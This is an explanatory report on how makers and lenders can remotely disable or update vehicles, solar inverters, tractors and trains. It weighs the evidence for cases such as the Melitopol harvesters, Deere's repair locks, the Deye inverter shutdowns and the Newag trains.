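# Remote disablement and over-the-air updates in vehicles, solar inverters and farm machinery

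## How can a maker reach a machine after it has been sold?

Remote disablement means making a machine unusable from a distance. It is possible with many cars, buses, solar inverters and tractors because they stay in contact with their makers' servers after sale. The maker can use that link to read data, change settings and install new software. A remote channel is any connection that lets someone read data from a machine, command it or change its software from a distance.

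Such channels are now common. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 forecast that 96% of the cars built in 2030 will be connected. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.1 million Tesla vehicles received bug fixes over the network in the last quarter of 2024. One company can therefore alter millions of machines remotely.

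The equipment is much the same across industries. A vehicle or farm machine has a telematics unit, an on-board computer and radio that link it to the maker's servers. A solar inverter, which turns direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid, usually connects through the owner's internet router or a SIM card. The servers, known as the back end, hold customers' accounts, send commands and distribute updates, and may be run by the maker or a service company. Inside a vehicle, the telematics unit passes messages to controllers, small computers that each control a part such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. A car can have more than 100 controllers, each with its own firmware, the software that operates a device's hardware.

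A maker can send a machine remote commands and over-the-air (OTA) updates. A remote command is an instruction, such as stop, lock or reduce output, that the machine's existing software carries out at once. An OTA update replaces that software without a workshop visit. A command can only use functions the software already has, whereas an update can add new ones.

### Why the channels exist

The most obvious reason for a maker to keep a connection to a machine is to repair it. Carmakers can replace faulty software while the car is in the owner's driveway, and they now carry out some safety recalls this way. Inverter makers also use the connection to look for faults. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, an April 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, the European solar association, describes inverter makers as typically needing more access than anyone else, including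 the ability to update firmware, change settings and send control commands for troubleshooting.

Security is a second reason, because without remote access a software flaw remains until the owner visits a workshop. Even a connected car may wait a long time for a fix, because the fix passes through several firms. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* describes PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in a Bluetooth component that several carmakers used. The component's supplier released a fix in September 2024. The fix then had to go through the maker of the dashboard unit and the carmaker before it reached dealers, and some cars may still have lacked it almost a year later.

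Carmakers also sell theft recovery, which requires a way to find and stop a stolen car. Inverters also need a remote connection so that they can respond to the grid. *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters* (McCarthy, Marron and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes inverters that sense grid conditions and exchange messages with the electricity company or a third-party operator, so that a home battery can feed in power when demand is high. Firms known as aggregators manage many small plants in this way as a single flexible source of power. In some places the law requires a remote connection. SolarPower Europe reports that a recent German statute, the Solarspitzengesetz, will require remote control for solar plants as small as 100 kilowatts.

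Makers can also earn money from remote access. Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* that makers can sell functions by subscription, such as a stronger performance mode for towing, and switch them on without changing any hardware.

### One command, from the back end to the engine

General Motors can send a stop command to a stolen car through its OnStar service. According to GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*, the owner first files a police report, and OnStar's advisers then work with the police to locate the car. If the police chase the car, an adviser can remotely slow it to a stop.

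Operation CHARM's *OnStar Stolen Vehicle Slowdown Active*, a copy of GM's service text in a free archive of repair manuals, describes the steps inside the car. The back end sends a slow-down request to the telematics unit, which passes it to the engine controller over the car's internal network. The engine controller then reduces torque, the turning force of the engine, until the car slows to the requested speed, and the driver sees a warning of reduced engine power. It is typical for the telematics unit only to relay the request and for the controller that normally runs the engine to slow the car, though the archive stops at 2013 and newer models may differ in detail.

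GM has a second command, Remote Ignition Block, which does not affect a running engine but prevents it from restarting once the driver has turned it off. Both commands require contact with the car. OnStar says its theft service needs an active plan, a GPS signal and mobile reception, so a stolen car in a basement garage may be unreachable until it leaves.

The safeguards in this chain, the police report and the confirmation of the theft, are checks that people make before anyone sends the request. As the service text describes it, the engine controller acts on the message it receives, so anyone who could send a valid request from the back end would get the same response from the engine, even without a police report.

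### One update, from the build to the restart

According to Sghaier and colleagues, suppliers usually write the new software for a car's update and give it to the carmaker, which integrates it with the rest of the car's software and uploads it to its cloud servers.

Someone has to sign the software before it goes out. Code signing uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link between them. The signer keeps the private key secret, and the car carries the public one. A program first reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if even one character of the file changes. The private key is then used to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A controller that checks signatures will therefore reject a file that someone has altered on the way. It will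 still install a faulty update that has a valid signature, and it would install a malicious one signed with a stolen key. Careful designs therefore require signatures from more than one key.

Many in the car industry send updates using Uptane, an open standard that Hagen and colleagues describe as close to a de facto norm. Uptane uses two repositories on the server side. The Image repository holds the software and a signed description of each file that gives at least its name, size and hash. People control this repository and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository selects the files a particular car should install and is mostly automated. In the basic set-up, a car installs a file only if the signed descriptions from both repositories match.

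The exchange usually begins with the car. Tangade and colleagues write that the industry still concentrates on "pull-based" updates, in which the vehicle sends the first request. Under Uptane it then goes roughly as follows:

1. Each controller produces a signed report of the software it is running. A main controller bundles the reports and sends them to the Director.
2. The Director compares the bundle with its own database of the car and its controllers. If a signature or a serial number does not fit, it should drop the request.
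3. The Director works out which new files are compatible with one another and returns signed instructions that name the controller each file is meant for.
4. The main controller downloads the files for itself and the others, and verifies the signatures, the hashes and the time.
5. Each of the other controllers makes its own check before installing, though the standard lets the weaker ones make a reduced check.

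Tangade and colleagues ran Uptane's reference software for a car with 100 controllers and found that the bundle of reports was 98.6 kilobytes and took about 15 seconds to verify. They were proposing a replacement, so they had reason to stress the delay, but 15 seconds hardly matters for a car parked overnight. The gap between the standard and what companies build from it is a more serious concern. Hagen and colleagues summarise tests by Kirk and others in which the defences worked as designed, but certain attacks became feasible when an implementer left out a check, such as the one on the expiry date. They also report that an automated analysis by Lorch and others found six new weaknesses in Uptane, all of which its standards body acknowledged.

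The next step is installation, which in many countries falls under UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, lists the main requirements. The car must have enough power to finish the update. The user must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the update.

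According to Zastrow's summary, a car must be able to restore the previous version if an update fails. The software company itemis, which sells to the industry, says only that a failed update must lead to a safe state. This protects the owner less, since a car that cannot be driven is also in a safe state.

The fallback can conflict with another security goal. Old software often has known holes, so a good update system should stop an attacker from reinstalling it. A controller with room for two copies can meet both goals by keeping the old version until the new one has started properly, then blocking any return to it. Hagen and colleagues make preventing the return of old software an explicit goal of UniSUF, an update design from researchers at Chalmers University and Volvo Cars. UniSUF also prepares each package for one designated vehicle, so that it is useless in any other.

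### How far into the machine the channel goes

Few makers can remotely update all the software in a car. Sghaier and colleagues write that traditional remote updates often reach only subsystems such as infotainment (the screen, radio and navigation), and that in conventional designs the other controllers never receive new software after leaving the factory. The eSync Alliance, quoted by Business Motoring, describes a similar gap for brakes, steering and driver assistance. These controllers come from separate specialist suppliers, each with its own way of receiving software, and many are updated only at a service or not at all. The alliance promotes remote updating and has an interest in making the gap look wide, but the academic survey describes a similar limit.

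Newer cars group their controllers by area of the vehicle and connect them to one or a few powerful central computers, which are linked to the maker's cloud. Tangade and colleagues cite industry projections that adoption of this layout will rise from 2% in 2023 to nearly 45% in 2030. Sghaier and colleagues say the layout lets makers add functions such as adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping by update.

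A maker may still be able to reach a controller whose software cannot be updated. The engine controller in the OnStar example needs no new firmware to slow the car, because it was built with that function. What a channel can do to a car therefore depends on which messages each controller will act on, as well as which controllers can take new software.

Inverters are simpler and more exposed. The inverter is the main digital part of a small solar plant and handles communication for the rest of it. It directs the panels' output to the house, the grid or the battery. Its behaviour towards the grid depends on a group of settings called the grid profile, which a technician can change on site or remotely. In the EU, the standards EN 50549-1 and EN 50549-2 define these settings.

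Some of these settings limit the frequencies and voltages at which an inverter may operate. European grids run at 50 hertz, but the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when there is too much power. According to SolarPower Europe, inverters must work between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz and disconnect outside that range. They must also disconnect if the voltage stays below 85% or above 110% of its normal value for an extended period. "Ride-through" settings keep an inverter connected during brief dips and spikes. Anti-islanding protection disconnects it in a power cut, when a live inverter could endanger people repairing the line.

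The remaining settings control output. Active power is the part that does useful work, such as running a kettle. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment without doing work, and operators use it to raise or lower the local voltage. An inverter can also adjust its active power automatically, following a curve, as frequency or voltage changes.

So a person who can change the grid profile can shut down an inverter without a separate stop command. SolarPower Europe points out that manipulated settings could shut inverters off, or change their output in ways that shift local voltage or frequency. If enough inverters were affected, local grid conditions could move outside the range permitted for other inverters nearby, and those might disconnect too, even though nobody had tampered with them.

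A tractor, like a car, has a telematics unit and a network of controllers, some of which run the hydraulics and attached implements. International rules appear to cover its software updates but not its wider cybersecurity. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, lists agricultural vehicles, their trailers and towed equipment within the scope of UN Regulation 156, the rule on updates. Its list for UN Regulation 155, the companion rule on cybersecurity, includes cars, goods vehicles, trailers and some quad bikes, but no farm machinery.

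### Who else has access

The maker is seldom the only party that can use the remote connection. SolarPower Europe lists who usually has remote access to solar plants. The entries reflect DNV's view of the market average, and individual plants differ.

| Party | Small plants (up to 1,000 kW) | Large plants (above 1,000 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter maker | Yes | Usually no direct access once the plant is running |
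| Owner | Normally end-user functions only | Yes |
| Installer | Generally its own installations only | No, once the plant is running |
| Aggregator | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator | No direct access | Yes |
| Maintenance company | Often the same firm as the installer | Yes, generally under the operator's control |
| Other services, such as smart-home apps | Yes | Generally no direct access |

Small solar plants are more open to the maker than large ones. Their inverters send data to the maker's cloud. The owner, the installer and any monitoring platform work through an app, web portal or software interface that the maker provides, so the maker decides how much each of them can do. At a large plant, the operator's own control system checks the commands going in and out, but the maker still supplies the firmware.

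What each party can do once connected is less certain. In the study, DNV assumes that any remote access includes starting and stopping the inverter, changing its settings and installing software. It bases this on the weak access controls it has found in its own assessments, but concedes that many brands do restrict access, so the assumption is best read as a worst case. DNV also assumes that 70% of home and small commercial plants are online, though it estimates that the true share is above 90%, partly because some makers limit the warranty on unconnected inverters.

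Besides the carmaker, those involved in remote access to a car are the service company's advisers, the dealers, the owner with an online account, and the suppliers. Uptane lets a carmaker delegate to a supplier the right to sign firmware for that supplier's own controllers, so several companies may share the authority to approve software. With tractors, the dealer often sets up the machine and later diagnoses its faults from the office, as the installer does for solar panels.

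### Four ways to disable a machine

The most direct way for a maker to reach a machine is to send it a stop command. The machine must be online to receive the command but does not have to stay online afterwards. A car under GM's ignition block will not restart until someone lifts the block, even if the car goes offline.

A software update can stop a machine as soon as it is installed, on a later date or under a particular condition, with no further contact from the maker. SolarPower Europe therefore counts firmware and software updates as "delayed control" and wants any limits on remote access to cover them. The machine needs a connection only to download the update, and sometimes not even for that. An older version of Uptane describes a carmaker posting USB sticks to owners and dealers to repair a faulty keyless-entry device. A bad update can also disable a machine by accident if it leaves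 a controller unable to start.

The third way is to withdraw a licence or an authorisation. The hardware and software remain intact, but the machine will run, or offer a certain function, only while it has valid permission. The subscription features that Sghaier and colleagues describe are a mild form of this, since a function that the maker unlocks for a month locks again when the month ends. Whether the machine must be online depends on where the permission is kept. If it is kept on a server, the withdrawal takes effect only once the machine connects. If the machine stores a permission with an expiry date, it will lock on that date unless it receives a renewal, which it cannot do offline.

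In the fourth case, a product can stop without anyone sending it a command. Some products need regular contact with a server and stop when they lose it, whether because the maker has cut them off, the mobile network is down or the company has gone out of business. This dependence is a design choice. A car with OnStar loses its theft service where there is no reception, but it still drives, and SolarPower Europe notes that solar plants of any size can run under local control with no outside connection. Disconnecting a machine from the network therefore protects its owner from a remote stop command, but not from software that is already installed, and it may cause the machine to stop if it needs its server.

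## When have makers or dealers locked machines from afar?

The best-known case comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian forces occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, in early March 2022, and over the following weeks soldiers emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership there. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a May 2022 CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, says they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some of the machines went to a nearby village. Others were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely.

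### How good is the evidence from Melitopol?

Most of this account comes from one person, whom CNN describes as a Ukrainian businessman in the area and does not name, for his safety. CNN relies on him for the claim that the machines were locked remotely. There is somewhat better evidence for the theft, since a camera recorded one of the flatbed trucks with the Russian forces' white "Z" painted on it.

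Much of the later coverage repeats CNN, but DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds a named company's support for the businessman's account. Agrotek-Invest had posted about the thefts on Facebook several times over the previous two months. Väderstad, a Swedish maker of farm machinery whose products were among the stolen goods, commented on the posts that the machines had been locked remotely. A Facebook comment is thin evidence, though, and DW does not explain how Väderstad knew.

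The story also grew as others retold it. DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) reports that all 27 pieces went to Chechnya, whereas CNN's source said only some did. When he described machines that would not start, he was talking about the harvesters. The first things the soldiers took also included a seeder, which usually has no engine and is pulled by a tractor. The number of machines disabled may therefore be well below 27, and none of these reports gives it.

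The reports also disagree on who disabled the machines. CNN's source doesn't name anyone. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, and The Washington Times (2022) credit the dealership. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credits the maker. Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credits "the owners", which for unsold stock could well mean the dealership. All four rely on the same ambiguous sentence from CNN, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The Drive noticed the gap and asked Deere for *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022), and DTN questioned the major manufacturers. Neither had received an answer when it published.

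In May 2022 the machines were apparently at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The businessman believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and he said the harvesters would bring in some money as spare parts even if the consultants failed. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone ever got the machines running.

### Which kind of lock would fit the story?

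The thieves noticed the lock only when they tried to switch the harvesters on, which fits a command that blocks starting, like GM's Remote Ignition Block, better than one that slows a running engine. Trucks carried at least some of the equipment, so the command could have gone out at any point between the theft and the arrival without anyone noticing.

The machines also seem to have been online. Somebody was still receiving their GPS positions when they reached Zakhan Yurt, and a telematics unit that can report its position can usually also receive commands. Crossing the border would not necessarily have cut the connection, since the Ukrainian-language contract for Deere's telematics service, JDLink, covers both Ukraine and Russia (John Deere, 2018), although the terms may have changed by 2022.

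The lock may also have been automatic. DW mentions that the machines had geofencing, which triggers a reaction when a machine's GPS position falls outside a virtual boundary. Software could then have locked the harvesters as they left the area, without anyone at Agrotek or Deere acting after the theft. A withdrawn authorisation would look the same to the driver. A lock triggered by losing contact with the server fits the account less well, because the machines were still reporting their location.

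In *CSO*, a magazine for security managers, the article *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022) instead attributes the shutdown to VIN-locking, a practice that began in the car industry and is named after the vehicle identification number. It means that a new electronic part works only after an authorised technician enters a code that pairs it with that particular machine. VIN-locking is unlikely to have stopped the harvesters, because it blocks replacement parts and does not affect a machine that still has all its original ones. It might have hurt the thieves later if they had tried to sell the electronics for use in other machines.

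### Doctorow's objection

Many readers enjoyed the story, but Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and technology policy campaigner, did not. In *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"* (2022), a post on his blog Pluralistic that restates a column from earlier that month, he argues that an enemy could use the same lock. To work on stolen harvesters in Chechnya, the lock has to be in the machines before anyone steals them, so it is also in the machines of farmers who have done nothing wrong. Anyone who can "pressure, hack, or convince" Deere can then use it on any of them. His first example is Russia, whose military hackers had already taken over parts of Ukraine's infrastructure and could use the lock against all of Ukrainian farming. He also mentions criminals and the US government.

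Doctorow also thinks Deere built its locks to control American farmers, by forcing them to use its dealers for repairs and by keeping the data that their tractors collect. The Melitopol case is not evidence for or against this, because a company could build repair locks without theft locks, or the reverse. The argument about capture does not depend on Deere's motive, since a lock built purely to deter thieves would be just as useful to someone who broke into the company's servers.

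He concedes that locks make stolen goods a little less attractive and make it harder for outsiders to load malicious code. But he thinks the risks outweigh these benefits, because an outsider could disable every machine at once and independent engineers could not repair bad code that the maker left in place.

John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, said in *CSO* that tracking and disabling are benefits of the technology because they give owners a chance to recover stolen vehicles. He also doubted that hackers could do much damage to a country's farming, because they would have to go through one of the big manufacturers and even then attack farm by farm, which he considered inefficient.

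Fulton is surely right that theft is the more common problem. DW describes the theft of farm machinery as a regular occurrence around the world and a heavy cost to farmers and insurers. Fulton's reassurance about hackers is less convincing. Doctorow fears an attack through the manufacturer, and Fulton agrees that hackers would take that route, but the two differ over what would happen next. If a person at the maker has to select each machine and confirm each lock, an intruder would have to work through the farms one at a time, as Fulton supposes. If the back end accepts a list of a hundred thousand serial numbers, locking them all would take hardly more work than locking one. A theft lock needs only the one-at-a-time arrangement, since thieves take a few machines at a time. There is no public information on which arrangement Deere uses.

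Doctorow's inconsistent account shows how little was known about who controlled the remote lock. He wrote on his blog that the dealership sent the code, but in the passage from his column that *CSO* quotes, he wrote that Deere did.

### How secure are Deere's systems?

Doctorow's case depends partly on Deere's software being easy to break into. He calls it riddled with amateur vulnerabilities and notes that the company had not submitted a single flaw to CVE, the public database of known security holes. An empty record more often means that nobody is reporting flaws than that a company has few of them.

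The best-known outside work comes from a researcher who goes by the name Sick Codes. In 2021 he and several colleagues reported flaws in Deere's online services that exposed information about customers and their machines. Because the flaws were in Deere's own systems, a break-in could affect many farms at once, but the published findings were mainly about data and accounts and did not include a demonstration of stopping a tractor.

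In August 2022, three months after the Melitopol story, Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas that he had gained full control of the touchscreen computer from a Deere tractor. He ran the video game *Doom* on it as proof. *A new jailbreak for John Deere tractors rides the right-to-repair wave* links this to a wider movement of farmers who bypass the makers' digital locks to repair their own equipment. Sick Codes needed physical access to the computer, so his work is little evidence of whether an outsider could lock a fleet. But it suggests that a patient thief, or the consultants in Chechnya, had a reasonable chance of unlocking a machine they already possessed.

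American farmers had for years been buying cracked Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to avoid waiting for a dealer. Doctorow remarks that if the Russians ever got the harvesters running, they would probably use Ukrainian software.

### The repair case against Deere

The farmers who bought this software were trying to get past a different kind of lock, one that needs no signal from Deere. After a machine develops a fault or receives a new part, it does not work properly until someone with the right software unlocks it. Doctorow describes farmers who had finished a repair and then waited days for a technician to come and type in an unlock code, which cost them hundreds of dollars.

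US law protects these locks through Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on software. According to Doctorow, a first offence of supplying tools to break them can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. In 2015 the US Copyright Office exempted owners who need to get past a lock to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle, including farm vehicles. Right-to-repair campaigners consider the exemption too narrow.

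The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, and five states eventually joined the suit. *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the complaint. It centred on Service ADVISOR, a program that connects to a machine's controllers to find faults, calibrate parts and install software. Deere gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a reduced version, which could not reprogram controllers and gave no access to Deere's database of known problems. The FTC alleged that this raised the cost of repairs and delayed them at planting and harvest, when delays hurt farmers most.

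Deere replied that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers, not Deere, carried them out. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument and let the case continue. He reasoned that Deere controls who may use the tool and so controls who can enter the market. The same reasoning makes the dispute over who locked the Melitopol harvesters less important. If Agrotek sent the command, it very probably used a system that Deere runs, and Deere could have given or withdrawn the power to send it.

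The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. The FTC says that for ten years Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include the means to reprogram electronic parts, pair new ones with a machine and restart a machine that has shut down because of an emissions fault. Western Ag Network's *Farmers Gain New Repair Rights in Deere Settlement* adds that users will be able to disable and reset electronic locks and immobilisers when a repair requires it. Deere had to provide most of this immediately. It must make offline diagnosis and reprogramming available by 31 December 2026, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026).

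Some Deere models use engines supplied by another company, and Deere needs that company's approval before it can release certain functions for those engines. In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Deere promises its best efforts to get that approval. The order does not name the company.

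The order will gain the force of law only when the judge signs it, and the FTC's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, lists the case as pending. Deere has agreed to follow the terms while the court considers them, but it neither admits nor denies the allegations. Farmers who brought a separate class action have a settlement with similar repair terms and a $99 million fund. Judge Johnston gave that settlement preliminary approval in May 2026.

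The settlement terms that the FTC lists help someone working on a machine in person, but they do not restrict what Deere can send to a tractor from its own servers, so Doctorow's worry about capture remains. The terms may also make theft slightly easier, since a program that lets a mechanic reset an immobiliser is also useful to a thief. The order allows Deere to require the owner's consent before an independent mechanic uses the tools on a particular machine, but how much this protects owners will depend on how Deere verifies consent.

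### The Deye inverters

In November 2024 some owners of solar inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company based in Ningbo, found that their equipment had stopped working. A message on the screen said they were not allowed to use the inverter in their country and should go back to their supplier.

Sol-Ark, a Texas company, sells inverters that Deye makes for it and has an exclusive contract for the US market. The inverters that stopped were cheaper units under Deye's own brand, which some customers had bought through other sellers. These imports were unwelcome competition for Sol-Ark. The owners lost their electricity because of a contract they had never seen, and some had no other source of power.

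Some accounts of the episode mention only the United States, while others add the United Kingdom and Pakistan. In its 2025 report on hidden radios in Chinese inverters, Reuters wrote that inverters had stopped in the US "and elsewhere" and that it could not determine how many.

Deye denied that it had controlled the devices remotely, which could be true in a narrow sense. An inverter's firmware can contain a rule that checks the inverter's location, for instance from the grid profile the installer selected, and prevents it from running in certain countries. Such a rule could stop the inverter without an employee sending a command at the time. But Deye would still have had to write the rule, and something would have had to make working inverters stop in the same month, such as a date in the software, a recent update or a change on the server. The last two require a remote channel. The denial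 therefore doesn't settle whether Deye can decide after a sale that an inverter should no longer run.

The proof that machines stopped is much stronger here than in Melitopol, because the owners were not in a war zone and could photograph the screen. The mechanism has not been established, and an independent examination of the firmware from an affected unit would help considerably to identify it.

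### The Newag trains

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, had supplied its Impuls trains to a regional railway in Lower Silesia, Poland. When the trains were due for a major overhaul, SPS, an independent workshop, won the contract. In 2022 SPS serviced several trains according to the official procedures, but they would not move afterwards, although it could see nothing wrong with them. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who examined the software to find out why.

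The group read the software from the trains' control computers and publicly reported in December 2023 that it contained hidden conditions that would stop a train. One version checked the train's GPS position against the coordinates of workshops that competed with Newag for repair work, and locked the train if it had stood there long enough. Others were triggered when a component was replaced or on a certain date. The result looked like an ordinary breakdown to the driver and the mechanics.

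Newag denied putting any such code in its trains. It suggested that others could have tampered with the software, questioned the safety of trains that hackers had worked on, and sued both SPS and members of Dragon Sector for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The researchers replied that they had found similar code in trains they had not altered. A court could decide the copyright claim, which concerns the right to copy and analyse the software, without deciding who wrote the locking code.

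These locks needed no connection, because the software already contained the trigger condition and the response, and the GPS receiver supplied the train's location. They were also very hard to detect. SPS found the cause only because it had a contract at stake and was willing to pay specialists. A railway that had sent its trains back to the maker would probably never have learned about the locks.

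### Cars that stop when a payment is late

The most routine use of remote disablement is in American car lending. Dealers and lenders who serve customers with poor credit often fit the car with a starter-interrupt device, a small box with a GPS receiver and a mobile connection that is wired into the starter motor's circuit. If the borrower falls behind on payments, the lender sends a command that stops the car from starting, and can then locate and repossess it. The lender or dealer adds the box after the car has left the factory, so the carmaker plays no part.

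In the 2014 investigation that Doctorow cites, The New York Times reported that about two million American vehicles had such devices. It described a mother in Las Vegas who could not start her car to take her sick daughter to hospital because she was a few days late with a payment.

These are the clearest examples of a lock used with permission. The borrower signs an agreement to accept the device, and lenders say that without it they would refuse many of these customers or charge them more. Doctorow doubts that the consent is worth much. He describes loans with deceptive terms and large final payments that set the borrower up to default, so that the dealer can repossess and resell the same car several times. He also points out that if the borrower claims to have paid and the dealer disagrees, the dealer can switch off the car and wait. Without the device, the dealer would have to send someone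 to collect the car, and the borrower would have time to object.

Some contracts also limit where the car can be driven, and the device enforces the limit automatically. Doctorow mentions families who drove out for a walk in the woods without realising that they had crossed a county line, and came back to a car that would not start. There was no mobile reception, so the driver could not call the lender or receive the lender's command to release the car.

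He adds that a break-in at a dealer puts every car it has sold at risk. He cites a 2010 case in Texas in which a former dealership employee disabled about a hundred customers' cars.

### Kadyrov's Cybertruck

Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, published a video in August 2024 of himself driving a Tesla Cybertruck with a machine gun mounted on the back. He thanked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, for the gift, but Musk denied giving him one. In September Kadyrov said that he had sent the truck to the front in Ukraine and that Musk had then disabled it remotely, forcing his men to tow it away.

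Kadyrov's word is the only public evidence that Tesla disabled the truck remotely. The claim is not absurd, because Tesla's cars have a permanent link to the company, but a breakdown would have looked much the same, and Kadyrov had already made one statement about the truck that Musk disputed. Only a record from Tesla's servers or from the truck itself could confirm the claim.

### Who acted, on what authority, and how strong is the proof?

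| Case | Who acted | Claimed or likely authority | Strength of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | Dealer or maker, unclear which | Recovery of the dealer's stolen property | One unnamed source and a comment by Väderstad; no figure for the machines locked |
| Deere's repair locks | Deere, with its dealers holding the tools | Software licence and copyright law | Strong that the restrictions existed; Deere does not admit that they were illegal |
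| Deye inverters, 2024 | Probably Deye, which denies remote control | Exclusive sales contract with Sol-Ark | Strong that inverters stopped; weak on how and how many |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Newag, according to Dragon Sector; Newag denies it | None that Newag claims | Detailed analysis of the software by a group working for a rival workshop |
| Starter-interrupt devices | Lenders and car dealers | Loan agreement | Strong; the industry sells and uses them openly |
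| Cybertruck, 2024 | Musk, according to Kadyrov | None stated | One man's claim |

The evidence is strongest where a contract allows the company to lock the machine, because the company then has little reason to hide what it does. It is weakest for the two wartime stories, which each involved no more than a few dozen machines but are the ones people most often cite to show that a foreign company could paralyse a country.

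The Deye case is the closest of these to what worries governments. The inverters were in people's homes and were part of the electricity supply, and they stopped over a dispute in which their owners had no part. If Deye's firmware stopped them on its own, as the company's denial implies, the case resembles the Newag trains more than the Melitopol harvesters, and watching the network for a stop command would not have revealed the problem in time.

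## What have inspectors found inside imported inverters, batteries and buses?

On 14 May 2025, six months after the Deye inverters stopped, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found undocumented communication devices, meaning radios or modems not listed in the product's documentation. Such a device could give someone a way into a power plant that its operator does not know about. TechCentral republished the story.

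### What Reuters reported

Two people told Reuters that experts who strip down grid equipment to look for security problems had found unlisted devices in some Chinese inverters. Reuters did not name its sources because they had no permission to speak to the press. Only one of the two said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

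The two sources declined to name the makers or to say how many devices there were. Reuters could not find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so the share containing radios is unknown. Reuters also didn't report what the radios were wired to or whether anyone had seen one transmit.

The story names several people, but none of them claimed to have seen a hidden device, so it looks better supported than it is. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, spoke about China's general interest in putting American infrastructure at risk. The head of a German solar company and a security specialist at SolarEdge, an Israeli inverter maker, discussed what could happen if someone switched off many inverters at once.

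The US Department of Energy (DOE) neither confirmed nor denied the discovery. Its spokesman said that getting makers to disclose and document all their products' functions was a significant challenge. He added that "this functionality may not have malicious intent", but that buyers needed to know everything a product could do. The Chinese embassy's spokesman in Washington opposed "the generalisation of the concept of national security" and complained of people "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements", but did not address the devices.

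In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the American security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources. The trade press could not confirm the story, according to pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025). Some of those who accepted the story had a commercial interest in it. In PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the head of the US solar trade association called it one more reason for Congress to keep tax credits for American inverter production.

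### Two explanations for an unlisted radio

Utilities typically put a firewall, which blocks unapproved traffic, between Chinese inverters and the internet so that the equipment cannot communicate directly with China. Under the hostile explanation, a cellular radio inside the inverter is there to bypass the firewall through its own link to the mobile network. The utility would see nothing unusual in its own traffic. If the radio were also connected to the inverter's controller, someone could use that link to switch the inverter off or change its settings.

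The innocent explanation is that makers often use one circuit board for several products. They might fit a radio for customers who want a mobile connection and leave it unused in the version for customers who don't. A reader commenting on Schneier's post said that makers also put the same multi-purpose chip, radio functions included, into all kinds of appliances to save development and storage costs. The manual's writer may then list only the functions that the customer ordered.

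A leftover radio can still be dangerous, because if a later update can switch it on, the maker or an intruder could use it as a hidden channel years after the sale. The two explanations may therefore both be true of the same radio at different times.

A published teardown could do a lot to decide between them. It would have to give the make, model, firmware version and place of purchase, so that other laboratories could buy the same product and repeat the work. The rest would depend on findings like these:

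| What to examine | Points to a leftover part or poor documents | Points to a hidden channel |
|---|---|---|
| The radio itself | No antenna, SIM or power supply | Works as delivered |
| Wiring | No data line to the controller that sets the output | A data line to that controller |
| Firmware | No code uses the radio, or only an advertised option does | Code accepts commands through the radio |
| Traffic | None, or only with the maker's normal service | Contact with a server the maker has not disclosed |
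| Other units | The same part in every unit, and in sister models that advertise it | The part only in units for certain customers, or disguised as something else |

The firmware would be the most informative part to examine, because a radio can control an inverter only if software acts on its messages. It is also the hardest to examine, as the Newag trains showed. A lack of radio transmissions proves little, since a device may stay dormant for months. But a cellular radio must register with a mobile network before it can exchange data, and another of Schneier's readers pointed out that in the United States those networks are under American control. The networks' records might show whether such devices had ever connected.

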